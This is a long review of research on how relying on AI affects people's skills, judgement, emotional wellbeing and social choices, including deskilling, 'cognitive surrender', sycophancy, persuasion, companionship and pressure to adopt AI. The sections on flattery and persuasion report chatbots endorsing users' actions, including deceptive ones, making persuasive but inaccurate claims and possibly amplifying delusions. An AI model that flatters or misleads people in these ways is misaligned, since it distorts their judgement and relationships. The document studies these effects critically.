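Calculators did little harm in schools. In 1986, Hembree and Dessart combined 79 classroom studies and found that students who used calculators generally got better at calculation and problem-solving. But those students still had to decide what to calculate, and teachers continued to teach arithmetic. A chatbot can read the problem, choose the method and write out the answer, which leaves the student much less to do. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so a person who has forgotten long division rarely needs it to check the result.

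Satellite navigation looks more harmful to skills. Dahmani and Bohbot reported in 2020 that habitual users had poorer spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. People with a bad sense of direction may use navigation more, so this alone doesn't prove that the device caused the difference. Using satellite navigation is like having a chatbot write a whole email, because the device makes all the decisions and the driver only carries them out.

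Airline pilots are the closest comparison for people who supervise AI agents. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues found that automation had left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact. Pilots had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. A programmer who watches an agent write code may similarly remember how to type a loop but find it harder to work out why the program crashes. The comparison is imperfect because an autopilot does a narrow, well-tested job, while an AI agent may be doing a task nobody has given it before.

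Each of the three earlier tools took over one kind of work, but a single chatbot can take over writing, planning, calculation and research, so relying on one could reduce practice at many skills at once. Margondai and colleagues also note that earlier tools mostly stored information or did sums, while generative AI composes thoughts. They say the idea that this makes AI more harmful is a hypothesis with only early and limited support.

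### When losing a skill matters

DOS users who forgot how to free up memory lost nothing important once Windows did it for them. A lost skill causes trouble when the tool stops working and the task can't wait. A pilot has to fly the plane as soon as the autopilot disconnects, while most people can write their report the next day if a chatbot is down for an afternoon.

More reliable AI tools fail less often, but they also give people less practice at stepping in when they do. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model of workers who step in when AI fails. In the model, workers who are less skilled than the AI but stay fully involved can close at most a fraction φπ(1 − π) of the skill gap in each period, where π is the chance that the AI works and φ reflects how fast they learn. If the AI works 90% of the time, π(1 − π) is 0.09. At 99%, it is about 0.01, so the maximum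 rate at which workers can catch up is roughly nine times lower.

A better AI can reduce total harm even if the worker checking it loses skill. Suppose an AI fails in 100 of 1,000 cases and a well-practised worker corrects 90 of those failures, leaving ten errors. A better AI fails in only 10 cases, and a worker who is out of practice corrects half of them, leaving five. The skill is still worth maintaining if one of those five errors could kill someone, or if all the failures come at once, as they would in a long outage.

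Failures that nobody notices are a harder problem. If the colonoscopy detector misses a growth, only a doctor who is still looking carefully will find it. Lawyers face the same problem with false citations, and translators with fluent mistranslations. People need the habit of checking for mistakes and enough of the old skill to recognize them. They may not need all of that skill, since an editor can spot a weak paragraph without being able to write a great one. The senior patent lawyers' results suggest that correcting AI's work can strengthen the ability to review. But these lawyers had learned to write patents before the tool arrived, and it isn't known whether someone can stay a good reviewer for decades without drafting anything.

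Some people want to keep a skill even if a tool never fails. They may enjoy being able to cook from memory, find their own way through a city or write to a friend in their own words. Cash and colleagues ask whether occasional refresher training could maintain skills that people mostly leave to AI, and how often they would need it, but nobody has established this yet. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Lenharo interviewed, hopes that knowing about deskilling will at least make people think about "which skills people want to maintain and which they're willing to outsource".

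## How reliance on AI affects thinking and judgement

AI can affect a person's judgement even if they keep every skill they had. They may accept a wrong answer because a chatbot gave it, or stop working out their own opinions. They may also find it hard to stop using a chatbot, or turn to it rather than to other people for comfort. A person can have any of these difficulties without the others, and the evidence for each is different, although headlines about "brain rot" treat them as one problem.

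### Following AI when it is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, which they define more narrowly than most people do, as handing over part of the work while still judging the result.

Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, who answered seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o about any puzzle. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

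In Experiment 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, about a third of them without AI. The rest had a chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

The second figure makes people look more gullible than they were. People without AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with access to it got 31.5% right, about 14 percentage points fewer. But they consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles. If having access made no difference on the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles they asked about. That would mean the chatbot's wrong answer replaced a right one in roughly a third of the cases in which people followed it. Shaw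 and Nave count every case in which people followed a wrong answer as surrender, including any in which someone thought hard and made the same mistake as the chatbot.

In Experiment 2, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They got fewer right than people with unlimited time, but followed the AI's wrong answers about as often. In Experiment 3, some participants had a reason to be careful, because they earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

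| Percentages | Experiment 1 | Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | Experiment 3, pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 92.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 79.8 | 80.0 | 57.7 |
| Puzzles solved without AI | 45.8 | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Puzzles solved with AI set to be right | 71.0 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Puzzles solved with AI set to be wrong | 31.5 | 30.7 | 45.5 |

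With pay and feedback, people rejected wrong answers about twice as often, though they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just stopped trusting the chatbot. The experiment can't show whether the pay or the feedback helped, because people received both together. Outside a laboratory, people seldom learn within seconds that they have made a mistake.

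It is less clear that pay and feedback reduced the harm from bad advice. People who received them also solved far more puzzles without AI, and their scores fell by about 19 points when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 12 for the others. Each person answered only one puzzle without AI, so the difference between these drops could be chance. But people seem to have become more careful in general, rather than better protected against the chatbot.

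### When it pays to follow AI anyway

In Experiment 1 the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and access to it still raised the average score, from 46% to about 51%. The share of answers it had to get right for people to break even is

(score without AI − score with wrong AI) ÷ (score with right AI − score with wrong AI)

For Experiment 1, this is 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%. Today's chatbots solve nearly all puzzles of this kind, so someone who followed them without thinking would do much better than someone who worked alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

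The break-even point rises with a person's own ability. It was about 53% for the people in Experiment 3 who had pay and feedback, mainly because they did better without AI and so had more to lose by following it. For an accountant who gets 98% of tax questions right, blindly following a chatbot would make sense only if it were extremely reliable. The formula also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is rarely true at work. For example, one invented case in a court filing can harm a lawyer more than ten well-worded emails help.

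People also need to notice when to doubt an answer, and the participants were bad at this. Those with AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for those without, and it did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In Experiment 3, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people felt about as sure when the chatbot had been set to give wrong answers as when it had been set to give right ones. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect in its title occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A plausible answer may therefore stop people from looking further, as they usually would after saying "I don't know".

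Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In Experiment 1, those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. Shaw and Nave didn't assign participants a level of trust, so these links don't show that teaching someone to distrust AI would improve their judgement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like AI, suggests that people who think of AI as a colleague or an autonomous scientist may trust it too much and examine its output less closely.

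The experiments used trick puzzles, lasted a single session and had little at stake. Real chatbots also make other kinds of mistakes, some easier to spot than a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle and some harder, such as a slightly wrong date in a long summary.

### What workers say about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI in office and other knowledge work. The participants described 936 work tasks they had done with AI, and said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took.

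People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking on the task. Those who were more confident in their own ability reported more, and said evaluating and applying the AI's output took more effort. Many workers described spending less time gathering information or writing and more time checking answers and fitting them into their work. Some said they didn't check because they were short of time, checking wasn't part of their job, or they didn't know the subject well enough to improve the answer.

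This survey did not test anyone's thinking, though news reports often cite it as proof that AI weakens critical thinking. Workers can report that a task felt easier, but they can't easily tell whether their judgement was as good as it would have been without AI. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower, and speed is much easier to observe than the quality of one's own reasoning.

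A drop in effort can also have a harmless cause. If a manager spends an hour comparing three suppliers one year and ten minutes reading an AI-prepared comparison the next, the manager may have become careless, or may have used those ten minutes to question the one assumption that mattered. The survey would record less effort in both cases. Similarly, Lee and colleagues note that people who use AI's text without editing it may have judged it carefully and decided it needed no changes.

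The survey can't show what causes what, either. Confidence in AI may make people check less, but people may also be more confident in AI on simple tasks that need little checking. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of task, but tasks of the same type can differ a lot in difficulty.

In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, people who had to wait before seeing an AI's answer, or had to work with it actively, accepted fewer wrong answers than people who got the answer with an explanation. A delay gives people time to form their own view, while an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

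### The essay study and what it says about the brain

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the study behind many of the "brain rot" headlines, is about that second worry, whether people still form their own views. The researchers assigned 54 people to three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students from universities around Boston and had 20 minutes for each essay. One essay question was whether we should always think before we speak.

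The students wore caps with electrodes that measured tiny voltage changes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers used these recordings to calculate connectivity, which is how closely the signals from different parts of the head are related. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Students who had used ChatGPT also felt less ownership of their essays and had more trouble quoting from them a few minutes later.

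Eighteen of the students returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose, but not to the level of students who had worked without tools from the start. Some commentators took this as a sign of lasting harm.

The recordings don't show brain damage. A recording of someone's leg muscles might show less activity when they take the lift than when they take the stairs, but that wouldn't mean the lift had injured their legs. Weaker connectivity isn't necessarily bad, either. Kosmyna told Nature, whose article Scientific American republished, that more activity can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to use "brain rot", "brain damage" or "dumb" when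 they describe the work.

Only the fourth session could show an effect that outlasts the use of ChatGPT, and it is also the weakest part of the study. It had 18 people, some switching from ChatGPT to no tools and the others from no tools to ChatGPT. They wrote on topics they had already covered, which may draw on different mental processes from writing about something new. The former ChatGPT users were also writing their first essay of the study without tools, while the people they were compared with had practised doing so. Students who moved from no tools to ChatGPT showed higher brain connectivity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool simply stops people from thinking. Kosmyna suggests that AI may do more good after people have worked on a problem themselves, which is plausible, but this session can't establish it.

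Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise more basic problems with the analysis:

- They calculate that the study would have needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized difference reliably. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings and didn't explain clearly how they had corrected for this. If no real differences existed, 1,000 uncorrected tests at the usual threshold would still produce about 50 "significant" results.
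- A "significant connection" in the study is one that was stronger in one group than in another. Counting such connections doesn't show how strong a group's connectivity was overall. By this count, the ChatGPT group even came out ahead of the group without tools in one band of brain-wave frequencies.
- The paper gives opposite accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

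Students' difficulty with quoting during the first three sessions is easier to believe than the claims about connectivity, but it may only mean that people remember less of a text they didn't fully write. Stanković and colleagues point out that someone can understand an argument without being able to quote a sentence from it. The study's researchers did ask students about their arguments, which would have been a better test of whether they had formed a view, but reported no results from those questions. On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, they acknowledge that they didn't separate coming up with ideas from writing them down. The data therefore don't distinguish students who asked ChatGPT to word an opinion they already had from those who asked it what to think.

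### Writing as a way of thinking

That distinction would matter less if people formed many of their ideas while wording them, as Grunewald (2026) argues in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. To write a report, a person has to keep the evidence and arguments in mind and decide how they fit together. When a sentence is hard to word, the idea behind it may be wrong. Grunewald quotes the editor Clara Collier, who sometimes struggles to write a transition between two points and then realizes that they don't belong next to each other. A language model given the same outline would probably write a smooth transition, and nobody would notice the problem.

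Grunewald thinks editing the AI's text afterwards is not enough, because people accept approximate words that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Grunewald, who knows AI chip smuggling well, had Claude Fable 5 write a paragraph about it. Claude wrote that the chips are easy to smuggle partly because they are compact. But smugglers mostly move whole servers, which are not compact, and usually relabel them and ship them openly. Most readers would accept Claude's claim because it sounds reasonable. A non-expert writing alone might make the same mistake, but would be more likely to notice that they didn't know how smuggling works.

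Grunewald objects to having AI compose text meant to convey the writer's own ideas, which is a narrower argument than the essay's title suggests. Grunewald recommends using AI to find information, analyse data, brainstorm and comment on drafts, and accepts AI's edits if the writer approves each one.

Daniel Kodsi, editor of The Philosophers' Magazine, defends the use of AI in writing. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026), which argues against him, summarises his defence as the claim that writers have always relied on outside help, such as dictionaries, style guides and editors. The comparison fits some uses of AI better than others. A dictionary supplies a word after the writer knows what they want to say, and an editor usually starts from a draft, but a chatbot that writes a complete essay is more like a ghostwriter.

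AI can also make a person think more. Mills describes in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* writing an abstract without AI and noticing points that had been easy to miss while skimming an AI version, some of them unnecessary. Mills then had Claude check the new abstract, agreed with one of its two criticisms and rewrote that part personally. Similarly, someone who has drafted a letter opposing a new road could ask a chatbot for the best arguments for the road. They would still have to judge the arguments, and might find one that nobody they know would have made.

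The case for writing without AI rests mainly on writers' experience, and no trial has established that people who write with AI end up with worse opinions. Contractor and Reyes found that students learned more facts when they could use AI on an essay, which suggests that writing every sentence yourself isn't always the best use of limited time. But a test of facts doesn't measure whether someone has weighed the arguments. The advice to write without AI is most convincing when a person doesn't yet know what they think, such as when choosing between two jobs or drafting a policy, and matters little for routine messages such as a note to rearrange a dentist's appointment.

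### Flattery, persuasion and similar ideas

Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, which makes them unreliable critics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models endorsed users' actions roughly 50% more often than people did, including some actions that involved deception. In the paper's experiments, participants discussed conflicts with other people, some from their own lives. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

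Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use that AI again, so people can't rely on their own satisfaction to judge whether advice is good. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized or kept returning to the chatbot. But because the researchers randomly assigned who got flattery, the experiments provide better evidence than a survey would that flattery changes people's judgement.

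Chatbots can also change opinions by arguing. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A person who judges an argument by how many facts it seems to contain could therefore be misled by a chatbot that makes many claims, some of them false.

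But persuasion isn't always a loss of judgement. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that presented evidence against it. The participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. People who change their minds because of good evidence are largely using their judgement as they should. Whether AI helps or harms depends largely on whether its claims are true and whether people can check them.

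If many people consult the same few models, they may also end up with similar ideas. Lee and colleagues use the term "mechanised convergence" to mean that people with AI produce a less varied set of results for the same task than people without it. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), readers judged short stories to be more creative on average when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were also more alike.

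That may be a good trade for one person writing one story, but a group loses variety. If ten committee members each ask a chatbot how to raise money for a school, each may bring a better proposal, but the committee may have three different ideas to choose from instead of eight. As Lee and colleagues caution, similar results don't prove that anyone has stopped thinking, because people can examine the same suggestion carefully and all decide to accept it. A group that wants variety can have its members write down their own ideas before anyone opens a chatbot.

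### Compulsive use and emotional reliance

Someone can use a chatbot for hours every day without depending on it emotionally, as many programmers do. The concern here is adults who find it hard to stop, feel distressed without the chatbot, or use it in place of friends and family. These problems differ from accepting its answers too readily, and measures that reduce one may do nothing for another.

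In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people, and reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use. Because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of daily use, this result does not show that heavier use caused these outcomes.

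Although this finding comes from a randomized trial, it is a correlation. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot. Someone who has just moved to a new city may talk to a chatbot every evening because they are already lonely. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

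The differences between randomly assigned groups were less dramatic. People assigned to talk about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. Voice seemed to have some advantages over text, but these were smaller among heavy users. These results don't support a simple rule such as avoiding personal topics.

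Other experiments have found short-term benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, by about as much as after talking to another person and more than after watching videos. The study also found that loneliness fell over a week of daily use. A week is too short to show whether people then see their friends less. If the comfort of a chatbot removes their reason to go out, they could be more isolated after a year even though it made each evening less lonely.

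Heavy emotional use appears to be uncommon among people who use general chatbots. Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT used software to analyse millions of conversations and surveyed about 4,000 users for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They found that emotional engagement was concentrated in a small group. OpenAI has an interest in finding that problems are rare, and the records can't show how people felt after closing the app. If harm is concentrated in a few heavy users, the average effect across all users could be close to zero even if those few were doing badly.

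In the most serious reports, people become delusional during long exchanges with a chatbot, which some call "AI psychosis". Shaw and Nave mention the risk that chatbots amplify delusional beliefs in vulnerable people. A plausible explanation is that chatbots flatter users, and agreeing with a false belief may strengthen it. However, individual cases can't show how often this happens or how many of those people would have become ill anyway.

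For most adults, the evidence doesn't justify treating ordinary chatbot use as an addiction. It gives more reason for concern about someone who uses a chatbot for hours a day for company and sees less of other people. The evidence can't show whether the heavy use or the reduced contact came first, but a friend doesn't need to know that to invite them to dinner.

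## Refusing on principle, and the pressure to use AI

Some people would avoid AI even if it made them more skilled, because they object to the companies behind it or to its effects on others. Ethical opposition was one of the clearest differences between non-users and occasional users in Gallup's workplace survey.

### Reasons that don't depend on harm to oneself

In *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), the academic Jonathan Chan argues that every use strengthens the AI industry. Companies track how much people use their models, much as advertisers track clicks, and treat that use as proof that people want the product. That encourages them to add AI to more software, including search engines and code editors, where Chan never asked for it.

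Chan acknowledges that this argument doesn't cover open models that nobody profits from, but would probably avoid those too. Honest users have to disclose what AI wrote for them, and disclosure also works as an endorsement. People whose peers all mention using AI start to think it must be useful. Chan calls this a "mass effect" and doesn't want to add to it, because even a careful user can't ensure that the people they influence will be careful.

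Brad East thinks people don't need an argument for refusing to use AI. East's New Atlantis essay *You Don't Have to Use AI* (2026) recommends the reply of Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's 1853 story who answers every instruction with "I would prefer not to". East doesn't object to other people using AI. The essay is meant for those who use it out of a vague sense of obligation, and it disputes commentators who call its spread inevitable. East replies that an inevitable future doesn't need anyone's help, and that the more disruptive a technology is, the more slowly people should adopt it.

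A forecast that something will happen is no reason to approve of it. A resident can be certain that a casino will open in town and still have no reason to gamble there. But if nearly all of a person's colleagues are going to use AI, abstaining may put that person at a greater disadvantage, so the forecast can affect whether abstaining is prudent, though not whether it is right.

East's claim that nobody owes an explanation for refusing AI is most convincing when friends or strangers are asking. A manager who requires AI use, or a teammate who waits longer for the work, can reasonably ask for one. East accepts that refusing has drawbacks, though Bartleby is a grim example of them. In Melville's story, he loses his job and dies in prison.

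### What a moral argument has to make explicit

William Bowman, an academic at the University of British Columbia whose work influenced Chan, complains in *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026) that people argue about the ethics of AI without stating what they think makes an action wrong. He first states his own rule, which is that people must not cause even a small harm if they have a harmless alternative, however much anyone would benefit. He holds people responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee.

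Bowman then asks whether one person's use of AI causes the harm that critics describe, and rejects most of the usual arguments:

- Electricity does harm only if it comes from a harmful source, and one user has no effect on whether a company builds a data centre.
- Training on copyrighted work may not hurt the people who own the rights, and Bowman thinks copyright itself does harm.
- The person who publishes bad AI output is to blame for it, not everyone who uses the tool.
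- Employers, not users, decide to dismiss workers.

The remaining argument, made by Bowman, is that it is wrong to do anything that gives the AI industry more power, because the industry uses its power to take scarce water and to replace skilled workers with AI that produces worse work.

Someone with a different moral rule could accept all of Bowman's facts and still disagree. Someone who believes using an artist's work without consent is wrong doesn't need to show that the artist lost money. Someone who weighs harms against benefits might decide that saving a nurse an hour is worth some extra electricity.

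Bowman originally concluded that merely using a model doesn't empower the industry, because the industry runs on investors' money and loses money on most subscriptions. Bowman thought that even a boycott by everyone on earth would leave the industry as powerful as before. That is hard to believe, since investors expect their money to bring in customers. In a later addition to the essay, Bowman accepts that usage figures may support continued investment, which is Chan's argument.

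### Testing the replies

A reader who finds AI immoral asked The New York Times's "Work Friend" column what to do. The columnist, whose answer Big Medium quotes, replied that one person's decision won't make a huge difference to the tech companies. The columnist advised the reader to use AI in limited ways and put the outrage into organized political action.

One person who quits AI has a small but nonzero effect. Suppose a company buys another rack of servers for every 10,000 regular users. Most people who quit make no difference, but about one in 10,000 brings the total below a threshold, so the company needs one fewer rack. On average, each person who quits saves a ten-thousandth of a rack, which is their share. Whether that is a good reason to abstain depends on how much harm AI does per user and whether benefits can outweigh harm. Chan's wish not to endorse AI doesn't depend on this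 effect, since people can refuse to recommend a film they find cruel without expecting to affect ticket sales.

In Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (2026), Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu raise a different objection, that campaigning for abstinence denies disadvantaged communities the tools that privileged people already use for college essays, homework and learning languages. Refusing is easier for people who are secure. Zetteler, who avoids AI entirely, runs her own agency, while Adams started using AI when she had to cut her budget.

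But that is a reason not to blame people who can't safely refuse, rather than a reason for someone in a secure position to start using AI. Bowman's rule already exempts people who have no choice. Students who do homework without AI may also lose less than Moore and Ogbunu imply, since practising with a plain chatbot lowered exam scores in the Turkish trial.

Moore and Ogbunu compare calls for abstinence from AI to abstinence-only sex education, which research has found ineffective. Such education fails largely because many teenagers who receive it don't abstain. The comparison is therefore a good argument against telling everyone to avoid AI, but it has little bearing on a person who does avoid it.

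They also believe that people who ignore AI can't criticize it well and become easy to manipulate. Bowman therefore uses some commercial models to understand them and teach others about them. East replies that nobody has to drive a car to see its exhaust. Both can be right, depending on the criticism. People can study a data centre's water use or a company's ownership without opening a chatbot, but anyone who says that AI can't draft a decent contract should have tested it recently. A few hours of testing would be enough and wouldn't make anyone dependent. Bowman spent about $10 on experiments.

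Moore and Ogbunu want "ownership and control" instead of abstinence. They propose that experts in the public sector, who don't depend on corporate profits, test AI for accuracy and fairness. These experts would work with communities to decide when, where and whether to use it. Someone could support the proposal and still refuse to use a chatbot. But one person can't put it into practice alone, just as one person can't change a company by boycotting it.

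People who refuse AI together have more power than the same number refusing separately. A publisher can replace one illustrator who won't use AI, but it can't easily replace all of them at once, so as a group they can bargain over how the company uses AI. A shared refusal also protects its members from having to compete with each other's use of AI. DC Comics' president, Jim Lee, said in 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated stories or art as long as he and a fellow executive were in charge. While that policy holds, an artist there can draw by hand without worrying that a colleague will produce pages faster with AI.

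### Why two students may both use AI and regret it

Someone who abstains alone has no such protection. Suppose two students, A and B, take a course graded on a curve, so each one's grade depends on how they rank against the other. Using AI would improve their coursework, but they would learn less. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B abstains | B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
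| A abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A uses AI | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by using AI whether B abstains (4 instead of 3) or uses it (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both use AI and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had abstained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The numbers come from adding up rank and learning. Coming first is worth 4, a tie is worth 2 and coming second is worth nothing, while the extra learning from working without AI is worth 1. Whatever B does, using AI gains A 2 points in rank and costs 1 point in learning. Now suppose that the extra learning is worth 3:

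| | B abstains | B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| A uses AI | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by abstaining whatever B does, with 5 instead of 4 if B abstains and 3 instead of 2 if B uses AI. In the second case A gets the worse grade, but the extra learning outweighs it. Using AI gains A 2 in rank, so abstaining is better only if the extra learning is worth more than 2.

A nursing student learning to calculate doses is probably well above that point, while a student in a compulsory course they will never need again may be below it. Students can easily misjudge which side of it they are on, because they see their grades within weeks but may not notice for years what they failed to learn. Those in Turkey who practised with the plain chatbot didn't notice at all. If AI helps people learn, as it did at Middlebury, there is no dilemma, because both students gain by using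 it.

In some courses the best choice may depend on what others do. *Mathematical Modelling of Ethical AI Use in Higher Education* (2026) treats AI use in assessment as this kind of coordination problem. Such a problem can arise when falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose coming first is worth only 3 and the extra learning from abstaining is worth 1.5. If B abstains, A gets 3.5 by abstaining and 3 by using AI. If B uses AI, A gets 1.5 by abstaining and 2 by using it. Students would then abstain if they were convinced that their classmates would, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would use AI anyway.

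Widespread use might also make AI worse. When companies train models on text that earlier models wrote, the new models can lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, analysed a mathematical model in which people can do a task themselves, leave it to AI or not do it. If people would do the task without AI, and collapse is so strong that some still prefer to do it themselves, introducing AI always leaves people in the model worse off on average. In their numerical example of this case, half the population ends up using AI and the average benefit falls by a tenth. But they assume strong collapse rather than measure it, and AI models have kept improving while AI text has spread online.

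### How much pressure people feel

Many students feel pushed to use AI. For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College and 1,003 at other American colleges between June and September 2026. At Dartmouth, 39.9% felt they had to use AI on work outside class because so many of their peers did.

Students also reported much more AI misuse by their peers than by themselves. They may be hiding some of their own misuse or overestimating everyone else's. If they are overestimating, part of the pressure to use AI comes from a false belief, and a college could reduce that pressure by publishing accurate figures.

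*Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can’t* (2026), a poll by the social media company Fizz, found that 46.7% of students who use AI several times a day feel significant pressure to do so because they fear falling behind in the job market. Over half of all respondents (55.7%) would permanently ban AI, as would one in five of those heavy users. These percentages may not hold for students in general, because only 5,282 of the 9,727 people who answered the first question finished the survey.

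In interviews, students describe the same pressure. A Korean junior developer in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) said of AI at university that "not using it is just stupid", and another couldn't remember any professor telling students not to use it. A student in *It's OK Because* (2026) felt that classmates who used ChatGPT were ahead because they had saved four hours. But people who want to justify their own AI use have a reason to say that everyone else uses it too.

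An experiment avoids that problem by varying how many others use AI and measuring what people do. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Their answers could determine whether they got the subscription or money, so they had a reason to be honest. Parents offered about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. They did not think AI was any better when more teenagers used it, so they seem to have been responding to pressure rather than taking its popularity as a sign of quality.

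Bursztyn and colleagues also told some of the parents about the losses in the Turkish trial. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to skills, but offered just as much for the subscription. Of these parents, 57% preferred a world in which no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. This is what we would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, where people want everyone to stop but don't want to stop alone. The experiment also supports Chan's claim that each user makes others more likely to use AI. However, each parent answered for all four levels of use, so they may have thought their answers ought to differ.

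Some people use AI even though they wish it didn't exist, and the same is true of other products. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* describes students who use social media although they would prefer that nobody had it. The most common reason they gave was fear of missing out.

### How people judge those who use AI

Colleagues' opinions can also discourage people from using AI, or at least from letting others see that they use it. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers all rated an engineer on the same piece of code. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. In *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), participants in 13 studies consistently chose to pay workers, including real gig workers, less if they had used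 AI.

Reactions to AI use also depend on who is judging. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) describes a hiring experiment in which people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire those who did.

Some people will give up money to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) showed 491 people in Britain the results of others who had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis, some of them with AI. The participants could spend their own money to destroy part of that bonus. On average they destroyed 36% of it if the person had used AI for all five tasks and about 10% if the person hadn't used it at all, so AI use accounts for roughly 26 percentage points. The median participant destroyed only 20% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for every task, so a minority did much of the damage.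 Counting emojis is also unlike most jobs, because effort is almost the only thing to reward.

People change how they work to avoid such judgements. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Some knew that the evaluator choosing people for better-paid work would see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases and were 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for those whose reliance was private. They had some reason to worry, because when Almog later asked freelancers to rate each other, the raters penalized three accepted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on choosing an accurate partner.

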